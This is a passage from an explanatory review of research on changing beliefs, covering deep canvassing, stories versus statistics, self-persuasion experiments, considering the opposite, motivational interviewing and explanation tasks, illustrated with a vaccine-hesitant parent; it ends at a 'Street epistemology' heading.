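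The effect was also small. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, a d of 0.08 is a shift of 2 points. The average voter assigned to the full conversation ended up more favourable to immigrants than about 53% of the comparison group (no effect would have given 50%). Averaged over the policies in the survey, strong support rose from 29% to 33%, so canvassers gained roughly one strong supporter of a given policy for every 25 voters who came to the door. These figures include people who ended the conversation almost immediately. Among voters who got as far as stating their view, d was about 0.12. Kalla and Broockman warn that a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to change public opinion detectably, but they add that few other campaign methods have shown any lasting effect.

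These voters also weren't selected for how firmly they held their beliefs. The organizations chose areas where they expected more hostility to immigrants, and the conversations worked on Republicans as well as independents, but the experiments measured attitudes across ordinary voters. They didn't test whether a story can change a false factual belief that someone is sure of.

Deep canvassing doesn't work equally well on every topic. INDY Week, a North Carolina outlet, reports that abortion was the one topic on which Kalla and Broockman found no effect. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens tested the method on criminal justice in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025). Canvassers in Los Angeles County asked voters to support reducing the number of people in jail. A community organization held more than 1,400 conversations in mostly white neighbourhoods, according to Brock-Petroshius's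 dissertation, *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*. Half of the conversations meant to persuade voters openly discussed racism against Black people in the criminal justice system, and the other half left race out. Both versions had increased support a week later, even though earlier attempts to talk about racism had often achieved nothing or provoked a backlash.

However, the change was less durable than the one on immigration. It held up poorly after people saw an opposing message and after six months. But in the experiments on attitudes to transgender people, showing voters an opposing advertisement partway through the survey barely changed the effect. Attitudes to crime may be harder to shift for good, or the Los Angeles conversations may have differed in some way that nobody measured. Either way, we can't assume that every deep canvass will have effects that last four months.

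### Whether listening or the story does the work

Many organizers believed that listening was the essential part. Dave Fleischer, founder of the Leadership LAB, an early deep-canvassing group, told The Assembly that people remembered only what they had told the canvassers and that the canvassers had been nice. The immigration experiment couldn't show whether the organizers were right, because it added or removed the storytelling and the non-judgmental exchange together.

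In *Listen for a change?* (2025), Roni Porat, Erik Santoro, Broockman and Kalla tested the effects of storytelling and non-judgmental listening separately. Professional canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people like the canvasser more and think harder about the conversation, as the theory predicts. But it did not make the conversation more persuasive, and the story worked just as well without it.

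The second of the 2019 experiments had suggested the same thing. In its video-only condition, canvassers showed voters a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to force her to use the men's restroom until other customers stepped in. The canvassers mostly didn't tell their own stories or ask for the voters', and the effect was about as large as when they did both. The comparison was imprecise, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

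In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2021), Kalla and Broockman separately tested techniques that their earlier scripts had combined. Analogic perspective-taking means asking voters to recall a parallel experience of their own, and perspective-getting means telling them about the experience of someone in the other group. The results favoured perspective-getting, and conversations still worked when canvassers left out the prompts for perspective-taking. Kalla told INDY Week that the canvasser's own story was the most important one and that it had to be "a really good story".

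So what voters hear seems to matter more than what they say, which makes deep canvassing weak evidence that people have to talk themselves into a new view. Listening may still help at a real door, where people can walk away from a canvasser they dislike, whereas participants in the video study had agreed to take part. The experiment also tested listening as an aid to persuasion, not as a way to get people to examine their reasons for a belief. An AI system can apparently hold a deep canvassing conversation too. *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, reports a drop in prejudice of 0.12 standard deviations immediately after the conversation.

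### Stories against statistics

Stories persuade people more than no message does. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found that exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that fit the story and 0.19 with attitudes that fit it. With groups of equal size, those correspond to a d of about 0.35 and 0.39. But on average, stories aren't more persuasive than statistics. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2022) pooled 65 direct comparisons involving 13,113 people and found a difference of r = 0.016 in favour of stories, or a d of about 0.03, which chance could easily explain.

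An average near zero can hide differences that cancel out, and some appear when researchers separate the outcomes.

| Meta-analysis | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* | Statistics stronger | Statistics stronger | Story stronger |
| Oschatz and Marker | No difference | Story stronger | Story stronger |
| Choi and colleagues | Story raises perceived risk | Statistics help under some conditions | Story stronger |

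The top row comes from *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), which covered health campaigns. The bottom row comes from *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025). All three reviews found that stories influence people's intentions more than statistics do. The 2015 review suggests that intentions depend more on feeling, which stories arouse, while beliefs and attitudes depend more on thinking, which statistics prompt.

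The disagreement over attitudes may come from what the stories were compared with. Oschatz and Marker compared them with any message that set out reasons and evidence, such as a brochure, rather than with statistics in particular. They also had only 14 studies, because each one had to measure effects again after a delay. Stories kept their advantage on attitudes and intentions after the delay, although Oschatz and Marker had wondered whether their effects would fade faster, since someone absorbed in a plot does less of the careful thinking that is supposed to make persuasion last. Stories also had a stronger effect on behaviour, but that result comes from only seven comparisons.

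Stories, then, have shown no general advantage in changing false beliefs. The one partial exception is how dangerous people think something is, which is close to a belief. Even this can go wrong, as when Nyhan and colleagues' story of a baby in hospital with measles left parents more worried about the vaccine's side effects. The case for a story is better if the aim is to get a parent to book an appointment, and Xu found that stories had an edge in health messages promoting prevention. None of these studies looked separately at people with entrenched beliefs. Oschatz and Marker, for example, recorded the medium, the topic and whether the participants were students, but not how firmly people had believed the opposite.

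### Respect without agreement

Some of the most widely quoted evidence for personal stories is about whether they increase respect between opponents, rather than whether they change beliefs. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies on what makes people respect someone who disagrees with them about issues such as guns, abortion or immigration. Of 251 people asked what would make them respect an opposing opinion, 56% said facts and statistics and 21% said personal experience. In the experiments that followed, personal experiences usually earned more respect than facts did.

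In one of them, a research assistant posing as a passer-by talked about guns with 153 people in North Carolina, always taking the side the other person opposed. The assistant cited facts half the time and personal experiences the other half. Coders who didn't know which version they were reading judged that people treated the assistant as more rational, and with more respect, when the assistant cited experiences. Later studies found that the experiences had to be relevant to the issue. Someone who had gone bankrupt got no more respect for their views on guns than someone who cited facts. Experiences also worked better when they involved harm, and when the harm had happened to the speaker rather than to a friend or a stranger.

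Facts also increased respect, but less than personal experience did. In one study, 1,897 people read about a Black woman who disagreed with them on gun policy. They rated their respect for her at an average of 4.70 if she gave no reasons, 5.05 if she gave facts and 5.40 if she described an experience. Experience had this advantage only in moral disagreements. When people disagreed about something like blenders, or already agreed, facts earned just as much respect.

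Kubin and colleagues deliberately did not study persuasion, though the title of their paper can suggest that they did. A voter can come to see an opponent as a reasonable person with understandable motives and still vote as before. *Listen for a change?* similarly found that listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but did not increase their agreement. Respect is worth having for its own sake, and it may keep a conversation going long enough for other methods to work. Kubin and colleagues speculate that people could begin with experiences and bring in facts later, but they didn't test that order.

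### Whether the speaker has to be a peer

These experiments test the "people like the listener" part of the common view least. The canvassers in the immigration experiment had an average age of 25, and just over half were Latino. They were strangers to the voters and often not much like them. The conversations about immigration worked whether or not the canvasser was an immigrant, and those about transgender people worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender. A good story evidently doesn't need a teller who resembles the listener or who lived through the events.

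Kubin and colleagues' final study comes closer to comparing the neighbour with the doctor. It asked 1,412 people about someone who opposed their view on immigration. That person was a layperson with a relevant experience of harm, a scientist who had researched the effects of immigration policy, or a layperson who had read some facts. Average respect was 4.64 for the layperson with the experience, 4.46 for the scientist and 4.04 for the layperson with facts. Expertise therefore helped a good deal when the opponent relied on evidence. The layperson with the experience was respected more than the scientist, but the two differed in what they said as well as in who they were. People who strongly valued science respected the scientist just as much as the person with the experience.

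An experiment could isolate the effect of the speaker by having a doctor and a neighbour tell the parent the same story, or cite the same study, and then measuring what the parent believes. Neither Kubin and colleagues nor Kalla and Broockman did this, so their results can't show that a peer persuades better than an expert.

### How much one story should count

Participants in that final study also rated the layperson's experience as truer than the scientist's research. This illustrates the main objection to persuading people with stories, which is that a story can change listeners' minds a great deal while teaching them very little. One person's experience may be untypical, and if stories work by keeping listeners from thinking of objections, they will block good objections as well as bad ones.

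Personal experience is evidence too, particularly about what a policy does to people, but its strength depends on how the story reached the listener. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that a new residency rule seriously harms 1 in 10 of the families it covers, or only 1 in 1,000. The voter then happens to meet one of the covered families and learns that the rule has seriously harmed them. This is 100 times more likely if the higher figure is right, so the voter should now be about 99% sure of that figure. Suppose instead that the voter heard the same story from a campaign that had searched through 10,000 families for its most moving case. The campaign would almost certainly have found a seriously harmed family under either figure, so the voter should stay at about 50%.

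A hand-picked story can show that a harm happens, how it comes about and what it is like to live through, even though it doesn't show how common the harm is. A voter who had never considered what a restroom rule would mean for a transgender woman in a restaurant learns something from the video that bears directly on whether the rule is a good one.

The reply gives much less help with the parent's question. Finding out whether a vaccine causes autism requires comparing how often autism occurs with and without it, and one child's history can't show that. The neighbour's one healthy child is barely evidence. Another parent's true story of a child diagnosed with autism soon after the injection is hardly better, because some children would get the diagnosis at that age anyway. But that second story is personal, relevant and about harm, the features that Kubin and colleagues found earn a speaker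 the most respect, so people who are wrong about vaccines may earn more respect with their stories than people who are right.

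## Arguments and scenarios people produce for themselves

Self-persuasion is a change of belief or attitude caused by arguments a person produces themselves. Experiments on it are a more direct test than deep canvassing of whether people can talk themselves out of a belief. A doctor who tried it with the parent would leave out the autism studies and ask why someone with the same worry might still decide to vaccinate, or ask the parent to picture the child vaccinated, healthy and starting school.

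Either request steers the parent, because the doctor has chosen which side to find reasons for or which outcome to imagine. If the doctor asked what was frightening about the vaccine, the same parent would come up with very different reasons. So self-persuasion may work because people find their own arguments more convincing, or because they move towards whichever side someone asks them to think about.

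### Speaking for the other side

In an early experiment in 1954, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King asked some people to give talks arguing for a position on movie theatres, the meat supply or a cure for the common cold, while others only listened. The speakers' opinions moved further than the listeners'. In a second experiment, published in 1956, people spoke against their own view of compulsory military service. Some improvised, and others read out a prepared speech with similar arguments and conclusions. The improvisers changed their opinions more. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, took the two experiments as clear evidence that, under some conditions, people's private opinions move towards what they have had to say aloud.

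Speakers changed their opinions more than listeners did, even though both dealt with the same side of the question, so producing the argument seems to have added to its effect. But few people are strongly attached to their views on the future of the meat supply, so the result may not extend to entrenched beliefs.

Two later studies give some reason to think the advantage would hold on issues people care about. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* (Sarup, 1981) compared an important issue with an unimportant one and found that improvising beat passive exposure only on the important one. *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship* (Little, 1972) found that improvising beat reading only when the experimenter had told people to argue back. This may be because improvising works partly by keeping people too busy to think of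 objections, which would make no difference for people who weren't objecting anyway. People with entrenched beliefs usually do object. However, people can care about an issue without having entrenched beliefs about it, and neither study tested people who were certain of something false.

The psychologist Elliot Aronson drew this line of research together in *The Power of Self-Persuasion* (1999). He argued that direct persuasion is inherently weakened by people's awareness that someone else is trying to change them. When people persuade themselves, they "are convinced that the motivation for change comes from within". However, this account concerns how the change feels to the person, and people can feel that way about a change in either direction.

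### Debaters who did not choose their side

Competitive debating allows a cleaner test, because the organizers assign sides at random and every debater knows it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round, debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. Just before the first speech, they answered questions about the topic and could win money for accurate answers.

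One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Some debaters on this motion estimated the chance that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone. If true, this would help the side proposing the motion. Debaters also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win at least half of the other debates on the motion, which measured how strong they thought the case was regardless of who presented it.

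At the start of the tournament, the two groups gave the same answers to the factual questions. After preparing, debaters who had to support a motion were 7 percentage points more inclined to believe the facts that favoured it than debaters who had to oppose it (d = 0.26). The two groups' confidence in the proposing side's case differed by 6 points (d = 0.23). In a third test, debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The side they had to argue had no clear effect on their choices until after the debate.

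These are gaps between two sides that moved in opposite directions, so each side moved only about 3 or 4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues also collected seven earlier studies, mostly from laboratories, whose average effect was 0.87, about five times the average across their own three measures. They suspect that laboratory researchers pick topics that leave plenty of room for self-persuasion and that journals prefer to publish large effects.

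The effect was small but hard to remove. The debaters spent an hour listening to the other side and could afterwards list more arguments for it, but the gap between the sides did not reliably shrink. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. More experienced debaters persuaded themselves about half as much on the facts, but just as much in their confidence. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been after the debates. The study didn't follow the debaters for longer than that, so it can't show whether the change lasts for months.

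Self-persuasion did not bring the debaters closer to the truth. The facts favoured each side about equally often, so a debater's assigned side did not help predict the right answer. The debate judges, who answered the same questions but had no side to argue, were slightly more accurate. Their answers gave them a 69% chance of winning the prize, against about 65% for the debaters.

This is strong evidence that the direction of a prompt matters, since a random draw decided which way each debater moved. It is weaker evidence about entrenched beliefs because, although many of the motions were controversial, the factual questions were about statistics most debaters had probably never looked up. The debaters' political leanings made a difference of only about 5 points to their factual answers, less than their assigned side made.

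### Why people might believe their own arguments

One explanation is that people know what convinces them. A doctor has to guess which fact would matter to the parent, whereas the parent may remember a trusted sister who had the same doubts and vaccinated her children anyway. The debaters had less scope to choose reasons that they themselves found convincing, because they were preparing arguments for a panel of judges.

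Another is that people search their memories for one side and forget that they did so. On average, debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. Suppose a debater starts out 50% confident that a motion is right and counts each argument as doubling the odds for the side it supports. While preparing to support the motion, the debater finds four arguments for it and three against. Taken at face value, these give odds of 2⁴/2³ = 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. An opponent who finds three for and four against ends up at 33%.

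Both should have stayed close to 50%, because people told to look for arguments on one side tend to find more for that side, whether or not it is right. The debaters made the same mistake as someone who trusts a campaign's hand-picked story, except that they picked the arguments themselves. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that the lopsided search accounted for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs, so something else must also have contributed.

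A third explanation is that people feel less pressure when nobody is giving them arguments, so they have less reason to resist. Outside pressure can weaken self-persuasion. Festinger and Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that a boring task had been enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than unpaid students did, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. The usual interpretation is that $20 was reason enough for students to say something they didn't believe, so they had no need to change their minds about the task.

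Finally, people may infer what they think from what they have said. Someone who hears themselves defending vaccination may conclude that they favour it. This explanation doesn't easily fit the debaters, who knew that a random draw had decided what they would say.

It also can't explain an experiment in which nobody argued for anything. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, told 50 students that they would write essays supporting either general or specialized college education. Before writing anything, they judged whether ten arguments, five for each side, were valid. Another 48 students judged the same arguments without expecting to write. Each student's judgments produced a score from −10 (everything favours general education) to +10 (everything favours specialized education).

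| What students expected to do | Gap between the average scores of the two camps |
|---|---|
| Write for their own side | 8.0 |
| Write nothing | 5.4 |
| Write for the other side | 1.7 |

Students who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many arguments against it as for it. Their final opinions also changed, although the experiment ended before they wrote anything. Greenwald concluded that arguing for the other side may change people's minds largely because it gets them to judge that side's arguments fairly.

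Assigning debaters a side pushes their judgment towards it. This can make someone who already leans the other way more even-handed by cancelling an existing bias, but it creates a bias in someone with no strong view.

The experiment was small, with 10 to 15 people in each of the four writing groups, and most of the change came from students who preferred general education. Their average score went from −3.4 without an essay to 0 when they expected to argue the other side. The average hardly changed among those who preferred specialized education, going from 2.0 to 1.7. Greenwald also warned that the fairness might extend only to new information. People who know an issue well have already learned to dismiss the other side's arguments, and the parent has probably been doing that for years.

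### Questions against statements

A few experiments test the third claim of the common view by giving some people arguments and having others think of their own. Loman, Müller and colleagues tried this with posters about alcohol in *Self-Persuasion in Media Messages*. In their first experiment, 131 people saw a poster for ten seconds and then said aloud everything they had thought while looking at it. The poster had either a statement, such as "You have to drink less alcohol!", or a question version of it, "Why do you have to drink less alcohol?"

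People who saw the question thought of 2.0 reasons to drink less on average, compared with 0.3 for those who saw the statement. They were also less annoyed and less likely to see the poster as an attempt to manipulate them. But the two groups did not differ in their attitudes to drinking less or their intentions to do so.

In the second experiment, 122 people sat in pairs in a laboratory set up as a bar. They watched film clips for an hour and could help themselves to free drinks. Each pair had either one of the posters or no poster behind the television. The table shows the average amount of pure alcohol they drank.

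| Poster | Everyone | Only those who drank alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 12.0 ml | 19.0 ml |
| Statement | 12.3 ml | 23.5 ml |
| None | 15.4 ml | 25.7 ml |

Loman and colleagues emphasize the results in the right-hand column, for the 71 people who drank any alcohol. Those who saw the question drank the equivalent of about 380 ml of beer, and those who saw no poster drank about 510 ml. The difference between the question and the statement was less certain, and was statistically significant only after adjusting for how much people normally drank. Among all participants, the question and the statement did almost equally well.

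The result also depended on excluding four people. Two had seen the question poster and announced that they would drink as many free drinks as possible. The other two had seen no poster and had found spirits that were not meant for them. With all four included, none of the differences was statistically significant. There may have been good reasons to exclude people who ignored the set-up, but removing two very heavy drinkers from the question group was bound to make the question poster look more effective.

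*Self-Persuasion in Media Messages* (Loman, 2019), a dissertation that includes these experiments, reports two further attempts. In one, 111 people either wrote reasons not to drink for a Facebook group or read other people's reasons. Writing made alcohol seem riskier but did not reduce how much they drank afterwards. Some of the writers posted their reasons publicly, which should have committed them more firmly, but they ended up less favourable to limiting alcohol than those who kept their reasons private. In the other experiment, 149 people took a beer-tasting test with the question poster, the statement poster or no poster, and neither poster made a difference. Loman accepts that the earlier reduction in drinking may have been due to chance. Loman also suggests that self-persuasion needs people to feel free, and that being told to write reasons or drink beer took this freedom away. This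 explanation could be right, but Loman proposed it after seeing the results.

Even if the question poster does reduce drinking, it may not have challenged anyone's beliefs, because most students could probably already name a few reasons to drink less. The parent, in contrast, doesn't think of the reasons against their own belief.

### Two reasons or ten

Self-produced reasons did much better in an experiment on helping. *Helping made easy* (Müller, van Someren and colleagues) studied people sitting alone in a student restaurant, some of whom were asked to write down why it is good to help others. A woman at the same table, secretly working with the experimenters, then asked each person for feedback on her eight-page essay. In the first study, with 60 people, 86% of those who had written two reasons agreed, compared with 44% of those who had written ten and 45% of those who had written nothing.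 The second study had 150 people, 30 in each group, and gave some of them the reasons from the first study that independent judges had rated best.

| What people did first | Agreed to help |
|---|---|
| Wrote two reasons | 90% |
| Wrote ten reasons | 33% |
| Read two reasons | 30% |
| Read ten reasons | 60% |
| Neither | 37% |

Writing beat reading by 60 points when there were two reasons, but lost by 27 when there were ten. The two-reason result is perhaps the most impressive evidence for self-produced arguments, because two reasons of their own persuaded people more than ten of other people's best reasons. But the groups were small, and such a large effect would need to be replicated. Also, probably nobody in the restaurant believed that helping is bad. The reasons reminded people of something they already accepted just before they had a chance to act on it.

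People can be persuaded more by coming up with a few reasons than by coming up with many, which researchers call an ease-of-retrieval effect. In the experiment that introduced the method, published in 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to remember times when they had been assertive. Those who recalled a few examples judged themselves more assertive than those who had to recall many, although the second group had produced more evidence of their assertiveness. Finding many examples is hard, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that there aren't many to find. In 1996, Michaela Wänke and colleagues found the same pattern with arguments. People who wrote three arguments for or against something moved further towards the side they had argued than people who wrote seven.

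Difficulty in finding reasons can be real evidence that few exist, as when a parent searches for a long time and finds only one reason to fear a vaccine. But the experimenter sets the difficulty by choosing how many reasons to ask for, and most people would struggle to find ten good reasons for anything. In the restaurant study, people did find two reasons easier to write than ten, but a statistical test showed no sign that the feeling of ease explained why they helped. Writing ten reasons took about six minutes and writing two took about two, so some people may simply have wanted to leave. Müller and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a medium-sized effect of asking for few examples instead of many, with perceived ease accounting for about half of it.

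The doctor could therefore ask the parent for a long list of reasons to vaccinate, get only good ones, and still fail to persuade them, because the parent might mainly remember how hard the list was to write.

### Picturing an outcome

Imagining a scenario can also change how likely people think it is. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning, without telling either group anything new about the election. In results published in 1978, each group thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did.

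Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) then tested whether imagining something could change what people did. They told some householders about the advantages of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those advantages. When later offered a subscription, the second group signed up at a higher rate. The study directly compared a self-produced scenario with supplied reasons, and it measured behaviour. But nobody's view of the world depended on whether they subscribed, and deciding whether you would enjoy a product differs from deciding whether a factual claim is true. Imagining yourself watching cable may even be a sensible way to find out whether you want it.

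Picturing an election result gives no evidence about who will win. Someone can imagine a Carter victory equally well whether Carter is going to win or lose, so imagining one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast. It changes forecasts anyway because people often judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. This shortcut, called the availability heuristic, is useful when things come to mind easily because they happen often, but it misleads people who have just been asked to picture an event.

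If people judge how likely a scenario is by how easily they can imagine it, then one that is hard to imagine should seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this with an invented disease. Some people read about concrete symptoms that were easy to imagine, and others about vague ones that were hard to imagine. Imagining the disease made people think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to imagine, and less likely if they were hard. A doctor who asks a parent to imagine measles might therefore lower the parent's estimate of the risk, if the parent has never seen a case and can't picture one clearly.

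Derek Koehler's 1991 review of imagination and explanation tasks describes a second process. To explain why something might happen, people have to treat it as true for a while. They then interpret the evidence as if it were true and stop looking for alternatives, and some of this persists after the task. That would account for effects beyond those of how easily they can picture the event, because they now also have an explanation for it.

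Adding details to an explanation can make it seem more convincing, even though each one makes it less likely to be true. Suppose a parent imagines that an injection causes a fever, that the fever inflames the brain, and that the inflammation causes autism. If the parent thinks each step has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 12.5% chance of being true (0.5³). Yet a parent who has worked out every step may be surer than one who has only a vague fear. This may help explain why corrections work less well on people who have come up with reasons for a false claim.

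Imagining an outcome sometimes justifies thinking it more likely. People overlook possibilities, and someone who has never considered how a plan could fail should raise their estimate of failure when they think of a plausible way it could. They have learned something, even though it came from their own head. It is a mistake to raise the estimate only because the scenario is now vivid.

### When more thinking hardens a view

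Abraham Tesser found in the 1970s that giving people time to think about something they liked or disliked often made their attitude more extreme, even though they received no new information and nobody chose which side they thought about. He called this the effect of mere thought. People's existing view guides what they remember and how they interpret it, so their thoughts become more consistent with one another and the view becomes stronger.

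This is a serious problem for the idea that people will change their minds if given room to think. Telling a parent who is frightened of the vaccine to "take some time to think about it" may have much the same effect as telling them to list its dangers. A similar process may explain some of the polarization in the capital punishment studies.

Merely thinking about a subject doesn't always make people's views more extreme. They need to know enough about it to have thoughts to organize, and those thoughts must mostly favor one side. Someone who starts with strong considerations on both sides may not become more extreme. But people with entrenched beliefs tend to know plenty of arguments for their own side, so they are among the least likely to reach the opposite conclusion by thinking on their own.

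### Looking for reasons to be wrong

If people's thoughts normally follow their existing views, prompting them to think in the opposite direction should help. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), which revisited the earlier experiment on capital punishment. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible while reading the mixed evidence. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

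The general instruction to be fair made little difference. The specific instruction to consider the opposite result greatly reduced the students' tendency to favour the study they agreed with, and their attitudes did not polarize in the usual way. Most people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do, while asking about the opposite result makes them take a step they would otherwise have skipped.

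Asking people whether they would judge a study the same way if it had found the opposite is better than asking "why are you wrong?", because it doesn't require them to give up their view. If a parent dismisses a study that found no link between vaccines and autism because the researchers took government money, the doctor could ask whether the parent would have dismissed the same researchers if they had found a link. A parent who says yes is applying a consistent standard, while one who says no has found a problem with the objection without the doctor pointing it out.

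Edward Hirt and Keith Markman reported in 1995 that asking people to explain how something could turn out in more than one way reduced the overconfidence that comes from explaining a single outcome. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first, but it had to be plausible. One good alternative seems to remind people that there are others, while a far-fetched one can make the original explanation look better. But Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that when people had to list many ways an event could have turned out differently, the difficulty of doing so made the actual outcome seem more inevitable.

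It also matters whom people are trying to convince. In four studies, Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012), in *Self-Generated Persuasion*, asked people to produce arguments to convince either themselves or someone else. People changed more when they aimed arguments against their existing view at themselves, and when they aimed arguments supporting it at someone else. Briñol and colleagues' explanation is that people try harder when they expect persuasion to be difficult, as they do when talking themselves into something they reject or winning someone else over to their own view.

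These results suggest that a doctor would do better to ask a parent what would persuade them to vaccinate than to ask how they might persuade a friend. The second finding suggests that a parent who spends the evening warning strangers online about vaccines may become surer of the danger without persuading any of them. Schwardmann and colleagues similarly speculate that political canvassing deepens the canvassers' own convictions.

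Much of the effect therefore comes from the direction of the prompt. Similar people become more or less confident in a claim depending on which side they have to argue or which outcome they picture. Without a prompt, they often move further in the direction they already favoured. There is some evidence that producing an argument oneself adds to its effect when the direction is held fixed, as in the early speaking experiments and the two-reason group in the restaurant, but the alcohol posters and the ten-reason group show that this added effect is unreliable. Nobody in these experiments had to argue themselves out of a false belief they had held firmly for years.

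Even a good question can't help people recall evidence they have never heard of, such as the studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Loman warns that self-persuasion will probably backfire when people can think of no arguments, or only bad ones, for the side they are asked to consider. A parent who sincerely looks for a reason to trust the vaccine and finds none could reasonably take that as a sign that there isn't one. Somebody would have to tell the parent about the studies first, and a question about the opposite result could then help the parent judge them fairly.

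## Questions that lead people to examine a belief

A doctor who asks a parent for reasons to vaccinate has already decided which side the parent should argue. The doctor can instead start from the parent's existing belief and ask how it fits with what the parent wants, how the vaccine would cause the harm they fear, or how they came to believe it would. This approach is called elicitation, which means asking questions that lead people to state and examine their own reasons, instead of giving them reasons. Its supporters hope that people will notice the weak points in a belief themselves if nobody is arguing with them.

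### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that draws out a client's own reasons for change. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick introduced it as an alternative to confronting people with the harm their habits were doing. The counsellor asks open questions, rephrases the answers, praises what the client has already managed and sums up at the end. The counsellor can give information, but asks permission first.

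According to Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, the counsellor listens for "change talk", which is anything the client says in favour of changing, and "sustain talk", which is anything in favour of carrying on as before. The counsellor encourages change talk and waits for sustain talk to die down before turning to plans, because planning too early can put a client off.

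A doctor might begin by asking the parent how they feel about the next appointment. The parent says the injection frightens them, but there is measles at the school. "You want to keep her safe, and right now both choices look risky," says the doctor. The parent agrees, and adds that worry about measles has been keeping them awake. That is change talk, so the doctor asks, "What worries you most about it?" The doctor could just as easily have asked more about the injection, so the doctor is steering the conversation here too, even though the parent supplies all the reasons.

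Motivational interviewing was designed for people who are ambivalent about changing. Ali and colleagues point out that most smokers who hesitate to quit already know that smoking is bad for them. A parent who is certain that the measles vaccine causes autism isn't hesitating in that way. Talking about measles might persuade the parent to vaccinate the child without changing the belief about autism.

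The evidence that motivational interviewing changes behaviour is mixed. *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier research found it successful for drinking and exercise but less effective for smoking. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review of 14 randomized trials on cancer screening, in which motivational interviewing did better than usual care, though the size of the benefit varied.

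To find out whether questions work better than arguments, researchers have to compare motivational interviewing with counselling that uses argument, rather than with usual care. He and colleagues found only a few studies of human counsellors that had done this. Clients resisted motivational interviewing less and were more satisfied with it than with confrontation, but it did not reduce their drinking or drug use significantly more.

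Counsellors care about change talk because they think it leads to change. Ali and colleagues cite a 2009 review that linked a higher share of change talk to better outcomes. But someone who is about to quit anyway will probably have more to say in favour of quitting. Change talk could therefore be a good sign of motivation without causing it, and coaxing more of it out of a reluctant client might not make them any more likely to quit.

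### Asking how it would work

People tend to overestimate their understanding of how things work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. It applies to everyday objects, natural events and social systems. When people try to explain something and get stuck, they become less confident that they understand it.

The same approach works as a way of questioning someone about politics:

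1. Ask how well they understand a policy and how strongly they support it.
2. Ask them to explain, step by step, how the policy would bring about its result.
3. Ask both of the opening questions again.

Suppose an interviewer asks a voter who strongly supports a cap on rents what would happen once the law passed. The voter says that landlords couldn't raise rents, so people could stay in their homes. The interviewer then asks what the landlords would do next. The voter guesses that some would sell, but isn't sure to whom, or whether that would leave more or fewer homes to rent. The voter now rates their understanding of the policy lower than before.

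Findings conflict on whether the voter also supports the policy less. Fernbach and colleagues, in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), concluded that this happens. Meyer, Enders and colleagues, in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024), summarize the 2013 finding as showing that people who explained how a favoured policy would achieve its goal then supported it less. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) registered plans for three close replications in advance. All three failed, and the researchers concluded that asking people to explain complex policies does not make them more moderate.

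That isn't so surprising, since the voter may favour the cap because high rents seem unfair, and gaps in their understanding of economics don't undermine that reason. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) places explanation tasks among the methods whose effects usually fade or stay confined to a single issue.

Explaining can also make people surer. In experiments, people who explained why something might happen then found it more likely. The result may depend on whether they get stuck and notice a gap in their understanding. A parent who has spent years reading about how an injection might harm a child's brain may have every step ready, and explaining the steps may only rehearse the story.

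### Street epistemology

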